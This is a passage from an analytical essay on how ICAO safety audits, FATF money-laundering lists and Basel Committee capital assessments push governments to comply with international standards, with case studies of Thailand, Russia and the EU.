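A state that does not intend to follow a standard can declare a "difference". This is lawful, but it shows foreign regulators where the state falls short, and they may eventually refuse to approve its airlines. Heffernan and Schwartz think this risk gives the state a practical reason to comply. The incentive works only if states know and report where they depart from standards. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, found that over 60 percent of audited states had an effective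 system for doing so. The rest may be departing from standards without reporting it, and perhaps without knowing it.

### How an audit becomes a percentage

ICAO began with voluntary, confidential assessments in 1997 and launched its universal audit programme two years later. By January 2025 the programme had covered 187 states, which oversee 99 percent of international air traffic, according to ICAO.

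Auditors work through a standard list of "protocol questions", which numbered 790 in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. The questions cover eight areas, such as pilot licensing and accident investigation, and eight elements of supervision, from having an aviation law to making sure known problems get fixed. A state fails a question unless it shows enough evidence for everything the question covers. It must then write and carry out a corrective action plan. ICAO calls each failed question a "finding", but most are far less serious than a finding of non-compliance in the IAEA's sense. Auditors identified 2,862 findings in 2025, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026).

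The results produce a score called "effective implementation", or EI:

**EI = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100**

Suppose a country builds no aircraft, so 40 of the 790 questions do not apply to it. If it passes 510 of the remaining 750, it scores 68 percent, close to the world average of 68.67 percent at the end of 2024. If it then trains more inspectors and passes another 30 questions, its score rises to 72 percent.

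Every question counts equally, so a missing procedure for updating regulations lowers the score as much as a failure to check how airlines maintain their aircraft. ICAO partly corrects for this by calculating a second score from 212 "priority" questions, which are more closely related to operational risk.

Governments are better at passing laws than at putting them into practice. In 2024 they scored an average of 78.3 percent for their aviation laws but only 57.1 percent for resolving safety problems, a score that had risen by just two points in ten years. Passing a law was also the easier response to the American reports on human trafficking. Aviation authorities have made more progress on qualified staff, where the average rose from 48.5 to 63.2 percent.

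A score can also be badly out of date, because ICAO changes the result for a question only after an audit or a formal check that the state has fixed the problem. ICAO carried out 20 of these audits and checks in 2025. At that rate it would need more than nine years to reach every member once, and some cover only a few questions. States can also ask to postpone an audit. ICAO told a regional meeting that there were seven postponements in 2025, including one by the Philippines. Serkan Simitcioglu, who took over the monitoring programme in 2026, sees a clear need to explore time limits on old results, though ICAO has not decided to adopt any.

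### The steps to a public warning

The most serious audit result is a Significant Safety Concern. It means that a government is letting somebody, usually an airline, use a certificate or approval without meeting the minimum requirements, and that this creates "an immediate safety risk to international civil aviation". ICAO's *Overview of USOAP CMA* (2023), a set of training slides, sets out the procedure:

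1. The leader of the audit team tells the state about the problem as soon as the team discovers it, so repairs can begin immediately. Evidence can also come from documents or other organisations, without a visit.
2. An ICAO committee confirms or dismisses the concern within 15 days. If it confirms the concern, ICAO sends the state a first notice.
3. The state has 15 days to reply with evidence of what it has done.
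4. If the committee considers the reply sufficient, it closes the case. Otherwise ICAO posts the concern on a secure website that all member states can read, and announces it in a bulletin.
5. If the concern is still open 90 days later, ICAO puts it on its public website.
6. ICAO removes the warning once the committee accepts that the state has solved the problem, normally after inspectors have visited to check.

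A state that does nothing can therefore expect a public warning about four months after the committee receives the evidence. This automatic timetable makes q high in the deterrence inequality. The IAEA's Board, by contrast, took almost fifteen months to forward its second finding against Iran. ICAO's Council approved the mechanism in 2006, before its members could know which of them would face a public warning.

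When ICAO hears of a possible problem, it can send the state a mandatory information request, which normally allows one month for a reply. If the state doesn't reply adequately, ICAO can fail it on the questions involved or open a safety concern.

Member states accepted publicity only gradually. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reported that 162 states had agreed to publish results from the first round of audits, but more than half allowed only an executive summary. When ICAO began issuing safety concerns in 2006, it shared them only with governments. ICAO (2010) recorded that a conference that year asked how the public could get enough information to make "an informed decision" about flying. Public warnings started in January 2014.

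The public still gets little detail. The website marks the country and the area of supervision with a flag, gives a standard explanation and lets the government reply. ICAO's *Mécanisme de partage des SSC non résolus avec le public* (2013), a presentation to African aviation officials, explains that the specific problem and the plan to fix it stay on the secure site. The standard text on ICAO's *USOAP Results* warns that a concern "does not necessarily indicate a particular safety deficiency" in an airline or airport. Passengers therefore can't tell which flights to avoid. The notice to governments is probably more powerful than the public one because foreign regulators can read the full finding.

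### The treaty's own penalties

The Chicago Convention also gives ICAO formal powers that it rarely uses. The Council can report a state's infractions to all members. If the state does not correct them within a reasonable time, the Council can also report them to the Assembly, where every member sits. The Assembly can suspend a state's vote. Heffernan and Schwartz describe suspension as optional, but Article 88 says the Assembly "shall" suspend the vote of a state found in default under the treaty's chapter on disputes.

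States seldom get that far. Most agreements on air routes have their own arbitration procedures, which are faster than ICAO's, and governments that complain to the Council usually settle before it decides. The Council first decided a dispute on its merits in May 2025, when it held Russia responsible for breaching the Convention in the 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice.

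A lost vote would do most governments very little harm. Heffernan and Schwartz note that a Council decision can matter more as a justification for other countries to close their airspace.

### Two regulators with markets to close

Much of the pressure to meet ICAO's standards comes from the United States and the European Union. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) itself assesses other countries' aviation authorities and rates each country Category 1 if it meets ICAO standards or Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. US airlines must also stop selling seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers (codesharing).

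Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023. Its airlines kept flying to the United States, their largest foreign market, but could not expand there. The FAA also sent experts to help Mexico's regulator meet the standards, so it combined the penalty Downs would recommend with the kind of assistance recommended by Chayes and Chayes.

The EU Air Safety List bans or restricts individual airlines, and often bans every airline certified by a particular country. In June 2025 it covered about 170 airlines, most of them because the European Commission did not trust the authorities that had certified them. A careful airline can therefore lose its European routes because of a weak regulator at home, which gives influential airlines a reason to press their governments for better inspectors.

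ICAO controls neither list. The FAA can downgrade a country with no open ICAO safety concern, and it can keep the rating low after ICAO closes a concern.

### Thailand: a government with a lot to lose

ICAO's auditors visited Thailand in January 2015. The Department of Civil Aviation had too few inspectors for a fast-growing industry, and the auditors' main concern was how the department certified airlines. According to Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*, the country reportedly met only 21 of the 100 criteria inspected.

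Japan and South Korea restricted Thai airlines in late March. They blocked new services and charter flights but let existing scheduled flights continue. ICAO did not put its red flag on the public website until 18 June, so the public warning added to the embarrassment but cannot have caused these first restrictions. The two countries' regulators acted on information that governments already had.

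Thailand depended heavily on foreign tourists, and its military government treated the problem as urgent. In October 2015 it replaced the department with a new Civil Aviation Authority. The FAA lowered Thailand to Category 2 in December, but this had little effect at first because Thai Airways had ended its last route to the United States a few weeks earlier. The EU reviewed the case that month and decided not to ban any Thai airline.

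The new authority had to recertify the country's international airlines, this time with proper checks, and hired British experts to help. In September 2017 it suspended international flights by about a dozen airlines that had not yet passed. ICAO removed the flag the following month, after its inspectors returned to check the work.

Thailand could have paid for more inspectors earlier, but it did so only after other countries had made the shortage expensive. This is closer to Downs's point that a lack of capacity is sometimes the result of a choice, although a managerialist could describe all this as building capacity and cite the foreign experts and the new authority as evidence.

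The FAA did not restore Thailand to Category 1 until April 2025, seven and a half years after ICAO closed its case. The FAA makes its own assessments and may have had good reasons to wait. But Thai airlines still faced some consequences of ICAO's finding after Thailand had satisfied ICAO.

### Russia: a government that did not yield

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western sanctions required foreign leasing companies to take back several hundred aircraft from Russian airlines. Russia kept most of the aircraft and let its airlines add them to the Russian register, although they were still registered abroad, mainly in Bermuda and Ireland. The Chicago Convention does not allow an aircraft to be validly registered in two countries at once, because it must be clear which authority is responsible for its safety. Bermuda's inspectors could no longer check the aircraft, so Bermuda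 suspended its certificates for them in March.

ICAO notified member states of a safety concern in June 2022, and the public flag followed in September. Russia continued to fly the aircraft.

The deterrence inequality helps explain why. Russia would have lost a large part of its airline fleet by giving back the aircraft, so G was very high. ICAO's finding added little to L, because the European Union, the United States and several other countries had closed their airspace to Russian airlines months earlier. By the end of April the EU had also put about twenty Russian airlines on its safety list, and the FAA had moved Russia to Category 2. Most of the regulators likely to act on an ICAO warning therefore had no more access to deny, and flights inside Russia don't need a foreign regulator's approval.

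Double registration caused Russia some trouble with countries that had not imposed sanctions. In spring 2022 Russian media reported that China was refusing to admit aircraft unless the airline could show they were no longer registered abroad. Russian airlines used other aircraft on those routes. China's decision came before ICAO's finding, so it is evidence that regulators take registration seriously but only weak evidence about the flag's effect.

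ICAO's members also used the political measures in the treaty. In October 2022 the Assembly condemned Russia's infractions, and Russia lost its seat on the Council, which it failed to win back in 2025. None of this made Russia return the aircraft. Russia instead reduced the number of doubly registered aircraft by buying some of them. From 2023 Russian insurers, using state money, paid several leasing companies for their lost aircraft, which allowed the foreign registers to remove them.

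### How many concerns close, and whether flying gets safer

According to its own figures, ICAO identified 46 safety concerns in 29 states between 2006 and October 2013. States had resolved 30 of them by then, seven quickly enough to avoid a posting on ICAO's website. The other 16, in 12 states, were still open. By October 2019 only three remained, according to ICAO's *Resolution of a Significant Safety Concern (SSC)* (2019), involving Bhutan, Eritrea and a group of five small Caribbean island states. ICAO raised its concern about Russia later.

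Most states that receive a warning eventually satisfy ICAO, though it can take years. Haiti needed almost seven. ICAO closes a concern once the state has removed the immediate risk, even if its wider system of supervision is still weak. A government might remove the risk simply by withdrawing a certificate it should never have issued.

The countries with open concerns in 2019 were mostly small or poor, which suggests that lack of capacity was a large part of the problem. Donors contribute to repairs, but not much. The fund described in ICAO's *Safety Management* received 463,579 Canadian dollars from seven states, including Russia, in 2013, when there were 16 open concerns. Other cases appear to involve dishonesty. ICAO (2025), a paper for African regulators, recommends looking for forged documents, and for documents issued by authorities that lack the technical ability to check them, before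 they lead to a safety concern.

ICAO argues that audits improve supervision. Among states with more than one audit between 2014 and 2024, the average score rose by 4.94 points from one audit to the next. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.76 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.34. A higher score does not always mean better inspections, because governments learn how to prepare for the questions and ICAO revises the list from time to time.

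The link to accidents is weaker still. ICAO compares the number of fatal accidents since 1975 with a projection that holds the accident rate at its lowest level from 1975 to 1999. Accidents fell while the projection rose with air traffic. But the gap reflects every improvement since 1999, such as better aircraft and collision warnings, and ICAO itself says technology and other safety measures contributed.

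A more convincing study would compare flagged countries with similar ones that ICAO did not flag. This would be difficult because fatal crashes are rare. There were four worldwide in 2025, down from ten the year before, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single crash killed 260 people (The Bangladesh Monitor, *Fewer air accidents in 2025, fatalities rise on catastrophic crashes*, 2026). Foreign restrictions also reduce how much a flagged country's airlines fly, which could lower their total accidents, so the study would have to use accidents per flight.

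## Money-laundering rules: how listing a country became costly

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international rules against money laundering (disguising criminal profits as legal income) and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The G7 governments created it in Paris in 1989, without a treaty and with a one-year mandate, and it now has 40 members. Its 40 Recommendations set out which laws governments should pass and what they should require of banks, such as finding out who really owns an account and reporting suspicious payments. The Recommendations are not legally binding, but FATF (2026) puts its network at more than 200 jurisdictions, a term that includes territories such as the British Virgin Islands. Most take part through one of nine regional bodies modelled on FATF.

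Like ICAO, FATF grades governments rather than companies, and its strongest regular measure is naming a country publicly. But an ICAO warning matters mainly to a few dozen foreign regulators, while thousands of private banks are supposed to use FATF's lists.

### The first list, and why FATF gave it up

For its first ten years FATF relied on members reviewing one another, and the members explicitly rejected blacklists. In 2000, however, they began to name "non-cooperative countries and territories". FATF listed 15 that June and another eight the following year. Most were small offshore centres such as Nauru and the Cayman Islands, but the first batch also included Israel, Liechtenstein and Russia.

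Several governments rewrote their laws quickly. Russia left the list in 2002 and joined FATF in 2003. Nauru held out longer before complying, but the United States had separately cut off Nauru's banks, so the list was not the only pressure on it. Myanmar, the last country on the list, came off in October 2006.

FATF abandoned the list because too many governments thought it unfair. FATF had listed only non-members, judging them against 25 criteria it had written for the purpose. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, whose members included most of the listed countries, disliked this approach. In 2002 they agreed to help assess countries against FATF's standards, on condition that FATF did not start another round of listing. FATF stopped adding countries and let the list dwindle.

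Its replacement began in 2007 and has produced the present lists since 2010. The new process applies the same tests to members and outsiders.

### From an evaluation to the grey list

Enforcement starts with a mutual evaluation, in which experts from other countries read a government's laws and then visit to see how well they work. The evaluators rate the government's technical compliance with each of the 40 Recommendations as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. They also rate its effectiveness in achieving 11 results, such as whether courts confiscate criminal profits, as high, substantial, moderate or low.

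Bad grades can lead to a special review. FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* gives the thresholds for the round of evaluations that is now ending. Any one of these is enough:

- partially compliant or non-compliant on 20 or more Recommendations;
- the same grades on three or more of six key Recommendations, which include making money laundering and terrorist financing crimes, checking customers and reporting suspicious payments;
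- low or moderate on at least nine of the 11 results, with at least two lows;
- low on at least six of the 11 results.

A country could therefore have perfect laws and still enter the review because its police and courts rarely use them. FATF can also review a country that refuses to join a regional body or publish its evaluation on time, or that a member nominates because of a specific threat.

The country then has a year of observation to fix what it can. If FATF considers the progress insufficient, it agrees on a corrective action plan with the country, and the government must commit to the plan at a high political level. FATF then publishes the country's name under "Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring", commonly called the grey list. Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025) explains that the Plenary, the meeting of all members, makes every decision to list or delist by consensus.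 Grey-listing thus combines a finding of non-compliance, a corrective action plan and public censure in one step.

Leaving the grey list takes about two years if things go well. Côte d'Ivoire joined on 25 October 2024 with a plan that covered bank supervision, information on company ownership, and prosecutions. In June 2026 FATF judged the plan substantially complete and approved an on-site visit, and it removed the country on 30 October, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). Namibia joined in February 2024 with 13 deficiencies. Inspectors spent two days in Windhoek in April 2026, and FATF delisted the country that June, according to Kaira's *Namibia removed from FATF grey list* (2026). Inspectors use these visits to check that reforms are under way in practice and that the government has the staff and political will to continue them.

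### The black list and its countermeasures

A government that makes no serious effort can move up to "High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action", the black list. FATF asks all countries to make their banks apply enhanced due diligence (extra checks on customers and payments) to anyone connected with a country on this list. In the worst cases it also calls for countermeasures. In North Korea's case, according to FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, governments should close any North Korean bank branches on their territory, limit business with North Koreans, and make their own banks end correspondent relationships (the accounts through which banks make payments for one another) with North Korean banks.

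FATF is a partial exception to enforcement without sanctions because it can call for countermeasures. It cannot legally order anybody to apply them, but its Recommendations require countries to be able to act when it calls for them, and a country that can't do so risks a worse grade in its own evaluation. National law often makes the call binding on banks. In Malta, for example, FIAU's *FATF Public Statements* (2026) directs firms to a regulation that requires enhanced checks for black-listed countries, and a bank that ignores this regulation is breaking Maltese law.

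FATF has also used countermeasures flexibly. It suspended those against Iran in 2016, after Iran agreed to an action plan, and restored them in 2020, when Iran had still not ratified two conventions, one on organised crime and one on terrorist financing. Iran has since told FATF that it has ratified both, but FATF considers its reservations too broad and says Iran has not completed most of the plan. FATF says it will consider suspending the countermeasures again if Iran ratifies and applies both conventions properly.

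It is very hard to tell what the countermeasures achieve, because since 2010 FATF has called for them only against Iran and North Korea, which were both already under severe American and UN sanctions. The grey list provides more useful evidence. For countries on it, FATF asks governments only to take its findings into account when they assess risk. It does not ask for enhanced checks, and it says banks should not cut off whole classes of customers.

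### The lists today

After FATF's October 2026 plenary, three countries were on its black list. FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and for enhanced checks on Myanmar. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) reports that FATF will also consider countermeasures against Myanmar unless the country makes progress by February 2027, notably against the scam centres operating there. FATF gave Vietnam, which is on the grey list, a vaguer warning with the same deadline.

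The same plenary removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list and added none, which cut the list from 22 jurisdictions to 18. The June edition of FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) lists Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen.

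By October 2024, FATF had reviewed 137 jurisdictions, listed 112 of them and removed 85 after reforms, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. Between then and October 2026, FATF removed 14 more jurisdictions from the grey list and added eight.

Few other bodies that rely on public censure can show a record as good as 85 removals out of 112. But at least seven of those eight additions (all except the British Virgin Islands) had already been on the list and left it in the previous decade. Their controls had not necessarily got worse, because FATF now grades effectiveness as well as laws, and a country that passed the old test could fail the new one without changing anything. Still, a country can complete the plan required for removal without solving its problem with dirty money.

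### How a list is supposed to reach a government

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, gives the best-known explanation of why governments respond to being listed. She argues that banks and investors can't investigate every country, so they look for a credible signal of risk. When FATF lists a country, banks and investors may restrict its access to capital, which gives its government a reason to change the law. The pressure should be strongest on countries that compete for foreign money. In her statistical analysis, listed countries were more likely than others to criminalize terrorist financing as FATF requires.

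A listing may lead to delays and paperwork rather than a refusal. A foreign bank might ask an importer in a listed country for more documents, hold its payments for longer, or decide that a small account is no longer worth keeping. The people who feel these third-party consequences first are often local bankers and businesses, who can complain to their own finance minister. In the Philippines and Thailand, industry groups and officials pressed for reform because they feared a listing. One official told the political scientist Jason Sharman that the prospect was like "a gun to the head".

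The finding about new laws does not prove that markets caused them. A listed country also has regular meetings with experts, a reporting deadline, and a corrective action plan that specifies which laws to pass. Chayes and Chayes would expect these to produce new laws even if no bank had noticed the list. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to check whether money leaves listed countries.

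### Does money actually leave?

The largest estimate, from the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021), is that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. That would be about $1.5 billion for a country with a $20 billion economy. The study covered 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Because grey-listed countries differ from others in many ways that also affect investment, Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to choose which of a large set of economic variables to control for.

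This figure is surprisingly large, since many developing countries receive less foreign direct investment than that in a year. The method can adjust for variables in the data, such as growth and inflation, but not for things that economists measure badly. For instance, if a government loses control of its ministries, investors may leave and FATF may list the country at about the same time. The estimate would then attribute some of the lost investment to the listing.

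Using quarterly figures from 2010 to 2015, Morse found that listing was associated with a fall of roughly 14 percent in cross-border bank liabilities, meaning what a country's banks owe to lenders abroad. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, reran her models and questioned the result because of missing data. Her model included controls such as government debt and interest rates, and the software dropped every observation that lacked any of those figures. That left 10 of the 47 listed countries and 656 of the 3,288 quarterly observations.

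The fuller version of this re-analysis first removed the controls but kept the same small sample. The estimate hardly changed, which suggested that the controls had little effect on it. Without the controls, the re-analysis could use 2,680 observations, including 88 countries that FATF had never listed. In this larger sample, the estimated fall shrank to between 2 and 3 percent and was no longer statistically significant. When the re-analysis filled the gaps in the data with estimated values instead, the effect became slightly positive and was again insignificant. It also found no reliable harm to foreign direct investment, World Bank aid or portfolio investment (foreign purchases of shares and bonds).

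These results are strong evidence against a typical loss of 14 percent, but they do not show that listing is harmless. The larger sample's margin of error still includes a fall of about 6 percent, which a finance minister would notice. An average can also hide severe losses in a few countries. None of these measures would capture slower payments or higher fees for an ordinary exporter.

Findings from other studies also conflict. One found less foreign investment after grey-listing, but it covered only seven grey-listed countries. Research on earlier lists found that some listed places attracted more money afterwards, perhaps because people who wanted to hide money used the list to find places to do it.

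Case-Ruchala and Nance also looked at how banks make decisions. A large bank has to consult dozens of official lists, which often conflict. It can also buy a risk profile of each client from specialist companies, which is much more informative than knowing that the client lives in Kenya. FATF's grey list may add very little to what the bank already knows.

Governments nevertheless behave as if a listing were expensive. They hire consultants to prepare for evaluations and rush bills through parliament to avoid being listed. A government can act only on the loss it expects, so a belief that L in the deterrence inequality is large can deter breaches even if the true L is small. This is a little like the British water inspectors' bluff, but harder to test, because a government cannot easily find out how much investment it would have received if FATF had not listed it.

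The belief probably arose largely because FATF's members include the United States, Britain and the big EU economies, whose banks handle most international payments. Publication alone would not have been enough, since bank regulators also publish grades of one another's rules, and there is little sign that markets react.

### Laws that exist mainly on paper

Critics object that FATF has been much better at changing laws than at stopping launderers. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, notes that 96 percent of states are compliant or largely compliant with the Recommendation to make money laundering a crime. Compliance is much weaker with the rules that cost banks money. Leaked files from HSBC's Swiss bank showed that bankers had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. When researchers posed as suspicious customers, banks often failed to screen them properly,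 and Nershi reports that banks in wealthy countries were among the worst.

FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that 84 percent of the results assessed in the world's least developed countries rated as low for effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Most of these countries nonetheless have the required laws in some form. ICAO's audits found a similar gap between law and practice.

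Turkey's removal from the grey list in June 2024 drew a more political version of the complaint. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Turkey delisting exposes financial watchdog's blind spot* (2024) argued that Turkey had satisfied FATF on technical points while its government still supported Hamas. The article describes a real gap between passing FATF's tests and enforcing the rules against everyone. But FATF had agreed on a plan with Turkey in 2021 and had to judge whether Turkey had carried it out. Adding a new condition at the end would have given other listed governments less reason to finish their own plans.

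FATF has responded mainly by changing what it grades. It added the 11 effectiveness results in 2013, and evaluations begun since then can put a country under review for poor results alone. In the newest round, each country also receives a short list of key actions to complete within three years. These changes are sensible, but prosecutions and confiscations depend on how much crime a country has and how honest its courts are, so evaluators will always find results harder to judge than the text of a law.

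### Poor countries

A listing can also hit countries that lack the means to respond. A country that depends on aid and on money sent home by emigrants has more to lose than a large economy if foreign banks pull back, and it has fewer trained officials to carry out the plan. In *Do Things Fall Apart?*, Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro (2024) challenge the widespread assumption that FATF's way of judging countries is infallible, and argue that researchers have paid too little attention to its politics and biases. In *Reassessing Structural, Contextual Constraints in FATF Evaluations*, Federici examines the evaluations of Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. He argues that weak institutions often cause the bad grades, but that evaluators treat them as background and so expect more than a government can deliver.

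FATF has largely accepted the criticism about poor countries. Under the criteria announced by FATF (2024), a country with bad grades now gets priority for review only if it is a FATF member, is on the World Bank's list of high-income countries and has more than two banks, or has a financial sector worth more than $10 billion, up from $5 billion. FATF will not normally prioritize a least developed country unless members agree that it poses a significant risk, and the country may then get two years of observation instead of one. FATF expects the changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists.

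That figure is a forecast for the new round, and the present list still reflects many decisions made under the old rules. Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen are on it, and few people would say their governments lack only the will to fix their banking rules. In June 2026 FATF also changed its sanctions standard so that sanctions do not block humanitarian aid, and in October it agreed to tailor its assessments for low-capacity countries, as The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reported.

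The reform also has a drawback. Government officials in small, poor countries now have less reason to fear a listing, and launderers may notice. FATF is assuming that little criminal money passes through these countries compared with London or Dubai, and that technical assistance will help them more than a public warning would. This is the managerial approach, limited to countries that clearly lack the capacity to comply.

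### Powerful countries

Russia is the hardest case for the view that the lists are purely technical. FATF suspended its membership in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, and the suspension still stood in June 2026, but Russia is on neither the grey list nor the black list. Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to go further, and in 2024 its finance ministry argued that Russia's partnership treaty with North Korea was reason enough to put Russia on the black list. Minfin's *FATF додала Кувейт та Папуа — Нову Гвінею до «сірого» списку* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, records that the February 2026 plenary once again took no new decision about Russia.

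Russia did fairly well in its last evaluation, published in 2019, so its grades alone would not lead to a review. But any member can nominate a country because of a specific threat, and the war and the arms trade with North Korea seem to qualify. The more likely obstacle to listing Russia is the need for consensus, because China and India are both members and neither has joined the Western sanctions. The European Union, which does not need their agreement, has put Russia on its own list of high-risk countries.

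Friendly governments can delay a listing without preventing it, as happened with Pakistan. When the United States and its allies proposed to grey-list Pakistan in February 2018, China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey at first objected, according to press reports at the time. China and Saudi Arabia then dropped their objections, and Pakistan went on the list that June.

FATF does list countries with powerful friends, and even some of its own members. Turkey, South Africa and Iceland were all grey-listed while they were members, and according to a Lawfare review of Morse's later book, FATF has grey-listed at least eighteen American allies. When the European Commission proposed its own list of 23 jurisdictions in 2019, including Saudi Arabia and four American territories, the EU's member governments rejected it unanimously. FATF's consensus rule protects some offenders, but it also makes it hard for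 a government to dismiss a listing as the work of its enemies.

None of the largest financial centres has been on the list. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence and security think tank, welcomed the 2024 reform but wanted higher standards for the centres that "continue to facilitate global illicit flows" (*FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries*, 2024). FATF's president at the time said it would hold rich countries with strong financial sectors to a higher standard (ACAMS, *FATF's New President Discusses Priorities, Next Round of Evaluations*). FATF had also just published its review rules for the first time, which makes it easier to notice when members depart from them.

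The United States will be an early test. In 2016 evaluators rated it non-compliant on company ownership, because criminals could easily form American companies without revealing who owned them. FATF raised the grade in 2024, after Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies. FATF adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and plans to publish it in December. If the grades are bad enough for a review, the Plenary will have to decide by consensus whether to list a member whose banks and currency give the lists much of their force.

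## Bank capital standards: published grades and no penalty

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for how much of its own money a bank needs to absorb losses. Its members are central banks and regulators from 27 jurisdictions. It cannot fine anybody and has no stronger body to refer cases to. Unlike FATF, it doesn't ask other countries to treat an offender with suspicion. Since 2012, experts from some members have compared other members' banking rules with the standards, and the Committee has published the resulting grades.

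The Committee's decisions have no legal force. Its members are regulators who "commit to applying agreed standards", according to BusinessWorld's *Banks to publish exposure to crypto assets from 2026* (2024). A standard binds a bank only after a national regulator or parliament writes it into law. In some places the regulator that made the commitment can do this alone, but in others it needs the approval of politicians who were not part of the commitment.

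### One ratio, worked through

The central standard is a ratio:

**Capital ratio = common equity ÷ risk-weighted assets**

Common equity is mostly money from shareholders and profits the bank has kept. The bank calculates risk-weighted assets by multiplying each loan by a percentage that reflects its risk. The minimum ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets is 4.5 percent. A bank also needs a buffer of 2.5 percent if it wants to pay dividends freely, so the practical minimum is 7 percent.

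Suppose a bank has lent €40 billion in mortgages, with a risk weight of 35 percent, and €60 billion to businesses, with a risk weight of 100 percent. Its risk-weighted assets are 14 + 60 = €74 billion. If it has €5.2 billion in common equity, its ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets is just over 7 percent.

Suppose that €20 billion of the business loans went to small firms, and that national law cuts the weight on those loans by 23.81 percent, as EU law has done since 2014. Risk-weighted assets fall to about €69.2 billion and the ratio rises to 7.5 percent, although the loans are no safer. The bank could pay out about €350 million to shareholders and still report 7 percent. The Committee's assessors look for differences like this between national law and the agreed standard.

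### How members grade one another

An assessment takes about a year, according to the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025). The member first assesses itself. A team from other members then compares its rules with the Basel text line by line, and two experts check each area. They disregard differences in wording that have no practical effect.

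For each remaining deviation, the team estimates how much it changes the capital ratios of a sample of banks. The sample normally covers at least 60 percent of the assets of the banks subject to the standard. The team also considers whether a deviation that is harmless now could become important within three years. It uses judgement for deviations that nobody can quantify, such as a weak rule on how banks supervise their own risk models, and these deviations can lower a grade but never raise it.

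The team grades each component of the standard and then the whole:

| Grade | Effect of the deviations on financial stability or fair competition |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant ("materially" until 2025) | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the member has not adopted the standard |

Members get no credit for rules stricter than Basel requires. As a guide, the overall grade should be no more than one notch above the lowest component grade.

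The Committee approves reports by consensus, but the assessed member takes no part in the decision. If the other members disagree among themselves, the report records the minority view in a footnote. An ally of the assessed member therefore has less power to block a bad grade than to block a FATF listing.

Some members complained that the assessments were too mechanical, according to NCAER's *Basel Committee at 50*. The handbook now repeatedly tells assessors to put substance over form. But assessors still examine only the rules, not whether banks follow them or supervisors enforce them. ICAO and FATF grade practice as well as law.

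### Repairs before the grade

The team gives the member a draft report with preliminary grades about three months before publication. The member can then improve its grade by changing its rules before a cut-off date. It can also ask for more time, normally no more than three months, if the change would be legally binding and make a material difference.

Members have often used this opportunity. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of Basel standards* (2020), a report to the G20 governments, says assessors found more than 1,200 deviations from the capital standards and members corrected most of them during the assessment. Members also corrected the vast majority of more than 200 deviations from a liquidity standard that requires banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a 30-day crisis. By the end of the first round in 2016, capital rules were compliant in 15 jurisdictions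 and largely compliant in three. The other nine were EU countries, which the Committee graded together as materially non-compliant.

These numbers are the best evidence that the programme works, because a published report would show only the deviations that remained. But they count deviations rather than members, and many deviations were probably small. Most members were also still writing their new rules, so they might have corrected some of the deviations anyway.

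It is also unclear why members made the changes. Chayes and Chayes would say that members welcomed a free legal review from foreign experts. Downs would say that members wanted to avoid a bad grade. The order in which members corrected their deviations could show which explanation is right. If the grade was the motive, they should have started with the deviations most likely to lower it.

The pressure is weaker after publication. The Committee does not require a corrective action plan, and under the current handbook a member has to report back only if it changes its rules. A member that makes improvements can ask for a better grade. The assessed authorities wrote the earlier follow-up reports themselves, according to Finadium's *Basel Committee publishes follow-up reports on Basel III implementation assessments*. *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*, an article on Risk.net,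 counted 98 flaws in these reports and found that authorities had addressed most of them, though some were "dragging their feet".

### The European Union's failing grade

In December 2014, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2014) graded the EU compliant on eight of 14 components and largely compliant on four. It graded the component on banks' internal models for credit risk materially non-compliant, and the one on counterparty credit risk (the risk that the other side of a derivatives trade fails to pay) non-compliant. A Canadian regulator led the assessment team, which included experts from Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, Switzerland and the United States.

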